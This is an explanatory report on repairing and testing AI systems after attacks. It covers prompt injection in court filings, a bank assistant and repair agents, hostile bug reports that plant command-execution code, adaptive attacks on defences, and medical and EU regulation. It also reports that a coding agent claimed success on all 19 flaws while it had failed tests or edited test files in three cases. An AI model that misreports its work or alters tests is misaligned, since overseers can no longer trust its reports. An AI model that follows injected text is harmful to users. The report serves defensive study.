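The average is low partly because it includes an old model, GPT-4o from 2024, which produced correct patches in about 10% of its attempts on these 41 flaws. GPT-5.2-Codex did so in 37%. The best combination, GPT-5.2-Codex with a program called OpenHands, repaired 22 of the 41.

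Of 571 failed repair attempts, 219 kept the software working but still allowed the attack, and 120 stopped the attack but broke something useful. In one case, the flaw was in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting language models to data. LlamaIndex ran database queries written by a model, and an attacker could use the database's ATTACH command to create files on the server. A repair program blocked every query containing the word "attach", including harmless ones that used it as a name. The human developers instead configured the database to refuse the action itself, so ordinary queries still worked.

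In another case, a chatbot displayed a model's output as a web page without removing dangerous code. The automated patch cleaned messages on one route through the program, but an attacker could use another route that skipped the cleaning. The developers instead put the check at the point of display, where all the routes meet. In both cases, the good repair controlled what the output could do rather than trying to recognise every harmful wording.

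Ma and colleagues replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of trying to manipulate a live model. This is a suitable test because the software should be safe even when the model has already obeyed the attacker. Their finding that flaws involving a model are harder to repair is less certain. The odds of a correct patch were about 40% lower for these flaws when Ma and colleagues accounted for one other factor at a time, such as programming language or severity, but only 22% lower when they accounted for all the factors at once.

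### Automated patches for ordinary flaws

An attacker who gets into a hospital's server through an ordinary software flaw can change records or advice without manipulating the model. Automated repair has made more progress on such flaws than on models. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, competing teams built systems that found and repaired flaws in real open-source software without human help. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and correctly patched 43 (61%).

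Xu, Sheng and colleagues compared four designs on 19 Java flaws from the competition. A fixed workflow always locates the fault, writes a patch and tests it, in that order, and tries again if the patch fails. A single agent chooses its own next step. A multi-agent system divides diagnosis, planning, patching and testing among specialized agents. The fourth design was Claude Code, a general coding assistant not built specifically for security repairs. Each system received the source code, an input that triggered the flaw, the recent change that introduced it, and a set of tests.

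| Design | Repaired with GPT-5 | Repaired with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Multi-agent system | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 of 19 |

Claude Code repaired the most flaws, but its lead of three flaws in 19 could be chance, and it used more tokens than the specialised systems. Dividing the work among several agents helped slightly with one model and worsened results with the other. One of the flaws that Claude Code failed to repair could trap a program in an endless loop. Claude Code stopped after its first fix without checking it against every input that triggered the flaw, while the multi-agent system with GPT-5 found a working repair.

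Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws. When Xu and colleagues ran the full tests themselves, they found that in three cases the program failed the tests or Claude Code had changed the test files. A hospital should therefore have a separate system run the tests, and the repair agent shouldn't be able to edit them.

These tasks were also easier than many real repairs, because the agents knew which recent change had caused the flaw and had an input that triggered it. After an attack on a decision-support system, investigators may have only a wrong recommendation and not know which component caused it.

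### False bug reports

An attacker can write a fault description that a repair agent will read. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, tested this on agents that repair software from written reports. They used a language model to write 750 hostile bug reports, five for each of 150 genuine ones. Each hostile version contained a request for the original repair and a request for extra code that would create a security flaw.

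One report described a real error in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The attacker's version added a fake error message and asked for a small "resolver" function to fix it. The agent repaired the original error and also added the unnecessary function, which would run any command it found in a particular setting on the computer. The patch passed all the project's tests because they checked only whether the library gave the right results.

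The researchers ran the same repair agent on three language models. The attacker could only submit a report and didn't know which agent would read it. An attack counted as successful if the patch passed the tests and the new flaw was connected to working code. On average, 51.7% of attacks succeeded.

That rate is for well-prepared attacks. Trad, Chen and colleagues tested hostile reports on a practice agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote those that failed, and kept only those that fooled it. A first draft would probably succeed less often, but a real attacker could test and rewrite reports the same way. In the Astropy example, the attacker would also need a way to change the setting before the new function could do harm.

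Automated checks missed many of the attacks. Semgrep, which searches code for known kinds of flaws, flagged between 32% and 40% of the harmful patches that passed the tests, depending on the model that wrote them. Bandit, a similar program, flagged 10% to 13%. When Trad and colleagues combined these tools with language models that read the report and the patch, the combined checks were correct 65.9% of the time.

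A hospital that automates its repairs could give attackers a new way to compromise its system. An attacker could report that the system ignores urgent notes from a certain clinic and ask for a rule that exempts those notes from screening. The complaint might be true, since a detector may well have flagged genuine notes. A repair agent that followed the request would remove the defence the hospital had just added for that clinic's notes, and tests that checked only whether the system still ignored urgent notes would pass.

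The hospital should treat a fault report as untrusted text, like a referral letter. The agent can work on a copy of the software, without patient data or passwords, and can propose a patch but not install it. A person who knows the system should compare the patch with the fault and question any code that the repair doesn't need, especially if it changes who can write to a record or which text skips a check.

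## Testing a repair before release

A patch or a retrained model can look sound and still fail to stop the attack, or it can stop the attack but give worse advice about patients when there is no attack. Before release, testers need to check whether the known attack now fails, whether related attacks also fail, including ones designed to get around the repair, and whether the system still handles ordinary cases correctly.

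### Repeating the known attack

Testers start by giving the repaired system the exact input that fooled the old one, which in the newborn's case is the record with the expert-consensus note. They need to run it several times. If the note worked half the time before the repair, one good answer afterwards is weak evidence that the repair worked, but five in a row would happen only about 3% of the time if the repair had done nothing.

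They should also run the old version in the same test environment. If it recommends zidovudine there too, the test environment differs from the live system, perhaps because of a missing setting or a different document collection. In that case, the repaired version's good answers don't show that the repair worked.

A pass has to mean the right treatment, not a refusal to answer.

### No successes in 300 trials

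An attacker can reword the note, so testers also try other wordings, other patients, other positions in the record and other routes into it. Suppose they try 300 such attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* of them fail is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. For small *p*, the expression is close to *e*^(−*np*), and *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, so:

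upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Attacks tried, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% chance of success per attempt is still too high if the attacker can try hundreds of times, as the earlier calculation for repeated attempts showed.

If one of the 300 attacks succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The developers may then fix that weakness and run the same 300 attacks again. Even if all of them fail this time, restoring the 1% bound requires testing on 300 new attacks, because the developers fitted the repair to the old ones.

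The attacks also have to be independent. Testers could reach 300 by writing ten versions of a note for each of 30 patients. If an attack's success depends entirely on the patient's record, they have effectively run only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%.

### Attackers who know about the repair

The rule of three assumes that future attacks will be drawn at random from the same pool as the test attacks, but an attacker who adapts doesn't choose attacks at random. Suppose that 0.3% of all plausible wordings get past the repair every time. A tester who tried 300 wordings at random would have about a 41% chance of finding none of them, and would correctly report an attack success rate below 1%. An attacker who searched until one worked could then use that wording on every patient.

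*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to them. The attacks bypassed most of the defences in over 90% of cases, though the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of them.

A near-zero attack success rate depends as much on the attacks in the test as on the defence. A hospital that receives such a figure from a supplier should ask whether the attackers knew how the defence worked, whether they could revise their attempts, and how much time and computing power they had. If the supplier only replayed known attacks, the figure shows little more than that those attacks fail.

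The 90% figure doesn't apply directly to hospitals either. The 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and injected commands, not false clinical evidence, and many real attackers can't practise on the system as freely as a researcher can. Sakib and colleagues studied a problem closer to the hospital's. Fixed attacks seldom got past their repair, but an attacker that could read the answer and rewrite the planted text succeeded in about three cases in ten.

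To test a repair adaptively, a hospital or supplier can give testers a description of the repair, a copy of the system and a fixed budget. Keeping the design secret from them would make the result look better without making the system safer, because a real attacker may learn the design. The budget should be realistic. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure in the way cryptography is if a cluster of ordinary GPUs could break it in 24 hours.

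One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. A failure to find one is more convincing the harder the testers tried, so the test report should state their effort along with the result, such as "no success in two weeks by three testers with full access".

Running the same adaptive attacker against the old and repaired versions is more useful than requiring that no adaptive attack succeed. Few repairs would reach patients under that requirement. Sakib and colleagues' rewriting attacker succeeded much more often without the repair, so a hospital would be safer with it. But the attacker still succeeded too often for the hospital to relax its controls on who can write to the record.

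### Checking ordinary cases by group

A regression test runs the old and repaired versions on the same unattacked cases, whose right answers are known, to find out what the repair has made worse. An overall accuracy figure can hide serious damage. Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, 200 of them newborns, and the old version is right 90% of the time in every group. The repair raises accuracy to 91% for everyone else but lowers it to 60% for newborns. Overall accuracy rises to 90.4%, although 60 fewer newborns get the right advice.

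Testers should therefore report results by patient group and by type of case, including the cases that the repair is most likely to harm. For a repair that discounts outside opinions, these are records in which a genuine specialist's note should change the answer. For a filter that looks for commands, they are discharge letters that contain real instructions.

New errors are easy to miss in small groups. If the test set has only 20 newborns and the repair causes no new errors among them, the true rate of new errors among newborns could still be as high as 14%, as the table shows. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have got worse when nothing has changed. Testers should check a suspicious group on fresh cases before they dismiss the result or abandon the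 repair.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance for companies that make AI medical devices, recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one. The comparison with the original matters because a system that lost half a percentage point of accuracy at each of ten updates might pass every comparison with its predecessor and still end up five points less accurate than the original. The guidance also recommends that manufacturers explain how they will keep an improvement in one measure, such as the share of sick patients the device detects, from causing an unacceptable loss in another, such as the share of healthy patients it clears.

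### Running the new version silently

Test cases never match live records exactly, so a hospital can run the repaired version on real patients' records for a while as doctors continue to see only the old version's advice. The software records every case in which the two versions' advice differs. If the system handles 1,000 cases a day and the advice differs in 2% of them, clinicians have 20 a day to review. They should see the serious differences the same day, because the repaired version may have flagged a dangerous dose that the old version missed.

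A silent run is a good test of ordinary performance, but it tests resistance to attack poorly because hostile records can be rare. If one record in 10,000 contains hostile text, the hospital would see one about every ten days. Testers can add records of fictitious patients that contain hostile text, as long as the software keeps these records away from staff who might act on them. A silent run also does not show how doctors respond to the new advice, since they never see it.

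During testing, patients still depend on a version with a known weakness. If an attacker is already exploiting it, the hospital should first block the attacker's route or withhold the system's advice in the cases at risk.

### Staged release and rollback

After the silent run, the hospital can use the repaired version for a small share of patients and increase that share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the repair causes a serious new error in one case in 1,000, and the hospital handles 10,000 cases a week. A full release would cause about ten such errors in the first week, while a release to 5% of cases would cause about one every two weeks.

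But a small release takes longer to reveal the problem. By the rule of three, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error, which would take six weeks at 500 cases a week. Meanwhile, the other 95% of patients would stay on the vulnerable version. A hospital under attack may reasonably accept a faster release and more risk of new errors.

Rollback means returning to the previous version if the new one causes harm. The hospital should decide before release what would trigger it, such as two confirmed serious errors, because people who have worked on a repair will be tempted to explain away bad results.

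Rolling back a security repair restores the vulnerability it fixed. A safer fallback might be the old version without access to outside letters, or no AI advice at all until the next repair is ready. The model, its prompts, its filters and its document collection also have to be rolled back together, since nobody may have tested an old model with a new filter. Any advice the faulty version wrote into patients' records will remain there after the rollback, and the old version will be able to read it.

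### FDA approval of planned changes

Automated tools can retrain a model or write a patch within hours, but the manufacturer of a US medical device can't always release the result straight away. It must generally apply to the FDA again if the change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

Once FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without another application. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. FDA's current guidance dates from August 2025. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, and the plan should say whether each is automatic or manual and how often updates may occur. The manufacturer must also verify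 that a change doesn't degrade parts of the device's performance that it wasn't meant to affect.

The December 2024 edition gives more detail on automatic changes. FDA was willing to consider them and suggested that manufacturers limit what the software may change by itself. If a change fails the manufacturer's preset acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device.

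These conditions suit some security repairs better than others. A manufacturer could plan to retrain a detector of injected commands every month on newly discovered attacks, and to release each version only if it catches a stated share of attacks and raises few enough false alarms. A plan to install whatever patch a repair agent writes would almost certainly be too vague, because nobody could specify the change or its tests in advance. A repair for an unforeseen attack may therefore require a new application, although a minor repair, such as a server fix that leaves the device's advice unchanged, might not.

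Automatic retraining gives attackers another chance to poison the data. The FDA asks manufacturers what controls would stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting data to change a model's performance. It also asks how users will see which version of the model produced a result. Investigators would need to know the version after a bad recommendation.

The guidance isn't binding, but the duty to seek authorisation for significant changes is. The guidance applies only to medical devices, so it doesn't cover the decision-support software that US law excludes from that category.

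### The EU's robustness requirement

The EU AI Act sets requirements for the system and leaves more of the method to its developer. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but a planted note would almost certainly count as an input designed to cause a mistake.

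Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't require adaptive testing. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which will partly determine what counts as "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

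The article also requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, so a developer whose repair lowers accuracy would presumably have to revise the instructions. Systems that continue to learn in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An automated repair program that trained on the system's own past advice could create such a loop.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems under the product safety laws in Annex I to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second.

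Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This could discourage thorough repairs, because redesigning an old system to make it safer might bring it under the Act, while adding a small filter might not. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

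## Courts, banks and armed forces

Most of the examples so far come from hospitals. Courts, banks and armed forces use similar models and face the same kinds of attack, but they differ in who can put text into the model's input and in how much harm a wrong answer does before somebody corrects it.

| Setting | Who can insert material | Who relies on the output | When an error would show | Ways to undo it |
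|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Parties, their lawyers and witnesses | Judges, court staff and opposing lawyers | Often when the other side reads the ruling, but later if it distorts a lawyer's private notes | Correction or appeal, unless a deadline has passed |
| Banks | Customers, merchants and anyone who can send a payment | Customers, loan officers and fraud staff | Hours or days after a theft, months after a bad loan | The bank can reverse a refusal but may not recover stolen money |
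| Armed forces | Hostile states, and anyone who publishes material that analysts collect | Analysts, commanders and allies | Possibly only after a strike | Commanders can cancel a plan but not a strike |

The public evidence also differs among the three. Real litigants have tried to manipulate AI in court cases. For banks, the best-documented case is a security test. For armed forces, the evidence consists of scenarios and some serious errors with no known attacker.

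### Hidden text in a Connecticut lawsuit

On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion asking a Connecticut court to find that the company had failed to defend the case. In the motion, he hid instructions for any AI model that reviewed it, using tiny white type on a white background. The model was to make its output agree with the filing and treat the clerk's earlier refusal of a similar motion as an error to correct. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) reproduces part of the hidden text. A second filing that day contained a shorter version.

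The judge, Walter Spader Jr., noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper. On 31 July he ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott kept hiding messages, including a greeting and a link to a SpongeBob video on the morning of the hearing. He told the judge that he had been auditing the court to find out whether AI was reading his filings, and that the later messages were jokes.

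Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision of 6 August at length. Spader did not find the explanation credible. He withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, so Elliott must now file every document on paper at the courthouse. The lawsuit continues. Connecticut's recently adopted rule on AI in court filings requires people to check what a tool produces but does not cover tampering with what a tool reads, so Spader relied on the court's inherent authority and on the duty to be honest with the court.

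The hidden text had no effect on the case. Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, and Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden "Prompt-Injection" Text In Filings* reports that the presiding judge denied the motion after reading a printed copy. Spader wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt," because the text was meant for any tool that a reader, including the defendant's lawyers, might use.

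His statement about AI covers only the review of filings. In preparing the decision, Spader used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian ruling on a similar case, and he used AI features in the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. The Brazilian ruling quotes the hidden command in that case, so if Spader gave Gemini the full text, Gemini processed an instruction addressed to AI systems. The instruction was about answering a lawsuit and was unlikely to affect a translation. But a court that keeps AI away from its filings can still give a model hostile text through other documents.

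In an email quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Elliott defended his audit by arguing that either no AI system would read the instruction, or one would, which would prove that the court was using AI. He left out the possibility that an opposing lawyer's software would follow the instruction and give the lawyer a slanted summary with no sign of the cause. When 404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, ChatGPT denied the motion and, when asked, reported that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. One trial is weak evidence of how other tools would respond, or even of how ChatGPT would respond a second time.

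White text works because software that extracts text from a file takes every character, whatever its colour. Optical character recognition (OCR) instead works from a picture of the page, where pure white letters can't be distinguished from a white background. This contradicts Harris Beach Murtha, and Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, who write that OCR would also pick up white text.

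Courts and law firms can use this difference to find hidden text. Bush and Gray recommend comparing the page as it appears with the text that software extracts from it. Words found only in the extracted text are hidden from a human reader. The check will raise some false alarms, because documents can have legitimate hidden layers, such as those that make a scan searchable. It will also miss text that is faint but not invisible. Elliott told 404 Media that light grey text on a paper filing could survive when the clerk scanned it, so even the sanction against him doesn't fully prevent this kind of attack.

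### The Brazilian petitions

The court did use AI in the Brazilian case that Spader cited. In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, fined two lawyers for putting white text in a petition. Their client, who drove farm machinery, was claiming overtime and other payments from his employer. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* quotes the command, which told artificial intelligence to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command it received.

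Brazil's labour courts use a generative AI system called Galileu to analyse filings and draft decisions. According to TNOnline, Galileu raised an alert and blocked suspicious content in a filing. The news agency Folhapress reports in *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) that the court then revealed the hidden command by changing the font colour. The judge fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 or $16,000, half the legal maximum. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* adds that the judge made the final decision after a person had verified the alert, and that the state bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days.

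The judge concluded that the lawyers had aimed the command at AI used by the opposing party or by the court. The wording fits the opposing party better, since a defendant contests a petition and challenges its documents. But according to OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of the Brazilian bar, the employer defaulted, so there was probably no defence for the command to weaken. Folhapress reports that the judge found no concrete harm to the proceedings and imposed the fine as a deterrent.

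The lawyers deny trying to manipulate the decision. In a joint statement reported in Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial*, they say they wanted to protect their client from possible failures of the AI tool and expect to have the penalty overturned. The wording of the instruction gives this explanation little support, because the instruction was for a weaker reply to their client's claim, not a more careful reading of it. One of the two said separately that she had not had access to the case file before the ruling.

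Other Brazilian cases followed within months. In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer R$32,800 for inserting hidden commands, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that an appeal judge refused to suspend the fine. In Rondônia, the bar suspended a lawyer while it investigated similar allegations, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

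In the most prominent case, Ferreira Júnior (2026) reports in *Moraes multa advogado por incluir comando oculto em petição para burlar IA* that Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer after the court's system found a hidden instruction in a petition to deny all of GPT's commands. A tool that obeyed the instruction would probably stop working on the petition rather than favour one side. The instruction would therefore be an attack on the system's availability, whereas the Parauapebas command was an attempt to change a system's output.

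Brazilian judicial bodies now treat prompt injection as a routine problem. CNJ (2026), a technical note on a security initiative for the courts, describes the risk as no longer hypothetical. It lists places where an instruction could be hidden, including the body of a petition, attachments, comments and file metadata. CIJMG (2026), a note from a judicial intelligence centre in Minas Gerais, recommends that judges punish intentional hidden prompts and report them to the bar and to prosecutors. It also recommends "defensive prompts", which warn a model about manipulation. In Sakib and colleagues' medical tests, such a warning helped only one of the two models.

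### The lawyer on the other side

Opposing solicitors may be more exposed than judges. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, argues that they are the most likely to run a third party's document through AI, as they have to get through disclosed documents, letters, witness statements and expert reports. Smith thinks the risk in disclosure is easy to overstate, because most disclosed documents were written before anyone expected a dispute, when their writers had no reason to include instructions for a lawyer's AI. The risk is greater in material written once a lawsuit is likely.

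Mistakes on the lawyers' side of a case also take longer to surface than mistakes in a judge's ruling, which goes to both parties, who can point out an error and appeal. A slanted summary stays inside a law firm, and the lawyer may discover that it left out an argument only after the deadline for making it.

An attack on a legal assistant can do more harm than producing a bad summary. Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, describe a December 2025 test of Vincent, a commercial legal assistant, by researchers at PromptArmor, a security company with the same name as the detector described earlier. The researchers hid text in a document and disguised it as a quotation from a witness. When a user asked Vincent for the document's direct quotations, its output included a web address belonging to the attacker, and a fake login page appeared over the conversation.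 A lawyer who typed a password there would have given it to the attacker. The supplier, vLex, fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

Lee and Wood conclude that the danger depends on whether anything inspects a document before the model reads it, and on what the software can do with the model's output. They advise firms to check documents when they enter the system rather than check the model's answers. That advice suits hidden white text, but vLex could also have stopped this attack by never displaying a model's output as a working web page. As with the database and chatbot flaws described earlier, limiting what the software can do with the output works even when screening misses the hostile text.

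Courts have a protection against planted evidence that hospitals lack. A judge expects each side's filings to be one-sided, and if a brief contains a false claim of expert consensus, the other side can see it and has every reason to attack it. A patient's record is supposed to be impartial, and no opponent checks it. The protection in court depends on the other side being able to see the text, having time to check it, and not leaving the checking to a model that has accepted the false claim.

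Parties control most of what enters a court file, but outsiders can add documents to some legal files. Bush and Gray point out that a competitor can submit earlier publications to the US patent office while an application is pending. The applicant's lawyers may then give those publications to an AI tool, so Bush and Gray recommend reading the extracted text of each one first.

### A two-cent transfer to a bank customer

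Anyone who sends money to a bank customer can add text to that customer's transaction history, because the sender chooses the payment description. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* how their security company, Blue41, used payment descriptions to manipulate the AI assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers.

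The attack began with a transfer of €0.02 whose description contained a prompt injection. The attacker then only had to wait for the customer to make a routine request, such as asking the assistant to show recent transactions. The bank's software fetched the records, including the attacker's description, and gave them to the language model. In the demonstration, the assistant then displayed what looked like a request from the bank to log in again. A criminal could use such a message to steal the customer's login details.

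The message is more convincing than an ordinary phishing email because it appears inside the bank's app, comes from the bank's assistant and can refer to the customer's real transactions. Sending €0.02 to each of 10,000 customers would cost only €200, though the attacker would need their account numbers and an account from which to pay.

bunq already had filters against injected text. Vissers and Van hamme report that a crude injection triggered them with high confidence, but that a more careful one blended in with ordinary payment descriptions. It didn't need to tell the model to ignore its instructions. The bank's filters therefore had the same blind spot as PromptGuard 2.

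The two companies discussed several remedies: giving the model fewer descriptions, separating data from instructions, restricting links to outside websites and watching for unusual answers. Restricting links is attractive because the software doesn't have to recognise hostile wording. If the app displays only links to the bank's own pages, the model can write a phishing message but can't send the customer to a fake login page. It could still tell the customer to phone a number, so the bank would need to restrict phone numbers as well.

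This account comes from the testing company, which was working for a client and has a commercial interest in showing that filters alone are not enough. It describes a controlled demonstration, not a theft from a customer. Vissers and Van hamme also report that they and bunq checked the fix together and found it worked. That result is stronger evidence if the testers tried new payment descriptions designed to get around the fix, as well as the one that had succeeded before.

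The assistant in this test advised customers, but payment descriptions could also reach a system that advises loan officers. Suppose a lender uses a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements. An applicant could have a friend send €2,000 a month with the description "salary". A detector of injected commands would find nothing, so the lender would have to check who owns the account the money came from.

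These two attacks would take very different lengths of time to discover. A customer who has lost money to a fake login page may notice within hours, although the bank may be unable to get the money back. The lender may learn of the false salary only when the borrower stops paying, perhaps a year later. By then the lender may have approved many similar loans, and if it retrains its model on the early repayments, the model will learn to rate such applicants as safe.

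### Military decision support and open data

Armed forces use AI to combine far more sources than courts or banks do. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military uses a system called Maven for several tasks, including targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. China, Russia and Israel are adopting their own systems.

Some of the data comes from sources that only armed forces and intelligence agencies control, such as sensors on satellites, aircraft, ships and the ground, intercepted signals and human informants. But these systems generally work better with more data, which creates pressure to add commercial and open-source information. In the extract of their article published by Homeland Security Newswire, Bresnick and Probasco warn that more data makes a system more useful but also more exposed to attack. They also note that AI can produce the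 synthetic images, forged documents and mass disinformation that an attacker would use.

An enemy may be able to alter open-source data just by publishing something, whereas altering an intercepted signal would require breaking into a secure network. If an analyst's system collects cargo records, satellite photographs sold by private companies, and social media posts, an enemy could post a false cargo record on several websites, and the system might treat the copies as independent confirmation. This resembles the problem with agents that all read the same patient record, except that here each copy appears to come from a different source.

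The enemy could also poison the training data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor, which suggests that an attack need not take many documents, although nobody has shown that so few could produce a military misjudgement of the enemy's choosing.

Corrupted data can also harm people the attacker didn't mean to harm. False ship positions meant to mislead a navy could also mislead the ports and merchant ships that use the same data. Bresnick and Probasco expect that an attack meant only to fool a targeting system could cause economic losses, civilian deaths and escalation.

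### What SABER is meant to find out

Published tests of attacks on AI come mostly from simulations or well-controlled physical settings. DARPA's description of SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown". It sets out a plan to reduce that uncertainty but reports no results.

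The programme aims to build an exemplary red team, equip it with tools for attacking AI and establish a process that the US military can keep using. The team targets autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. As background, DARPA lists attacks that use data poisoning, physical patches for evasion and model theft.

These attacks could look weaker or stronger in field tests than in the laboratory. Dust, distance and camera angle may stop a printed patch from working, but a crew under fire has less time than a laboratory volunteer to question the system's output. Testing a vehicle's cameras also wouldn't show how well a chatbot for intelligence analysts resists a forged document.

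### A cargo ship and an invented cargo

Business Today, citing CNN, reports that an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked an AI chatbot to evaluate the manifest of a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot combined open-source data with secret signals intelligence and falsely stated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence briefing, without verifying them. Commanders trusted the official format and authorised an interception. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship and warplanes took off before a last-minute intervention stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war". CNN did not name its sources, so the details are less certain than those of the court cases, where a judge published findings.

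Nothing in the report points to an attacker. Business Today describes the nuclear components as a hallucination that the model produced to fill gaps in the data. Bresnick and Probasco use the incident to illustrate the risk of combining different data sources, but if the model invented the cargo, corrupted data wasn't the cause. The incident is better evidence about the checks that came afterwards. All but the last one failed, and an attacker who had planted a false manifest would have needed to get past the same checks.

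The second use of AI did particular damage. The original answer might have shown which claims had a source and which didn't. Once the analyst reformatted it, commanders saw a document that looked like the work of trained staff. Automation bias affects people who know they are reading a machine's advice, and some of these readers may not have known that AI was involved.

Business Today also describes a US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 civilians, over 120 of them children. According to Bloomberg, Pentagon investigations found that an analyst had recorded years earlier that the former naval site was now a school, but in software with no link to the main target database. Planners relied on outdated images. There is no sign of an attack on the software here either, but an intruder who deleted the analyst's note would have left planners with the same false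 information.

### Mistaking an error for an attack

Investigators could in principle have determined whether the false claim about the cargo came from an attacker. If the nuclear components appeared in none of the documents the chatbot received, the model produced the claim itself, because of an ordinary error or possibly a backdoor. If one of the documents mentioned them, investigators would need to find out who wrote that document. But this requires the saved inputs and enough time, and a ship may leave the area within hours.

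Under pressure, people rely on what they already believe. Suppose attacks cause 1 in 100 serious errors in a military system, and investigators of one error find an unexplained change to a data source. Suppose they would find such a change in 50% of errors caused by attacks and 5% of ordinary errors. Out of 10,000 errors, they would find it in 50 of the 100 caused by attacks and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. The probability that an attack caused this error is then 50/545, or about 9%.

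Now suppose that the same thing happens in a crisis, when commanders believe that half of all errors are attacks. The same technical finding then raises the probability of an attack to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.025), or about 91%, which seems close to proof. If the commanders are also only 60% sure which country would be responsible, the probability that the country they suspect attacked them is about 55%, which is a poor basis for retaliation.

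RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), commissioned by the UK Foreign Office, analyses five scenarios in which adversaries attack AI in military systems or critical infrastructure. The researchers found that malfunctions are hard to tell from attacks and attackers are hard to identify, which can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. They add that identifying attackers becomes even harder as the tools spread to non-state groups.

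A government that mistakes an AI system's error for an attack may retaliate against a country that did nothing. If it instead takes a real attack for an error, it may correct the one bad output and keep using a system that the enemy still controls. The other side can misread events too. If US forces had boarded the cargo ship because of the chatbot's mistake, China would have seen an armed boarding and might not have believed a later explanation.

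RAND also warns that an attack on conventional forces could affect nuclear forces, because some countries use the same command, control and communications systems for both. An attacker who meant to disrupt conventional operations could accidentally interfere with nuclear command, and the target might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike.

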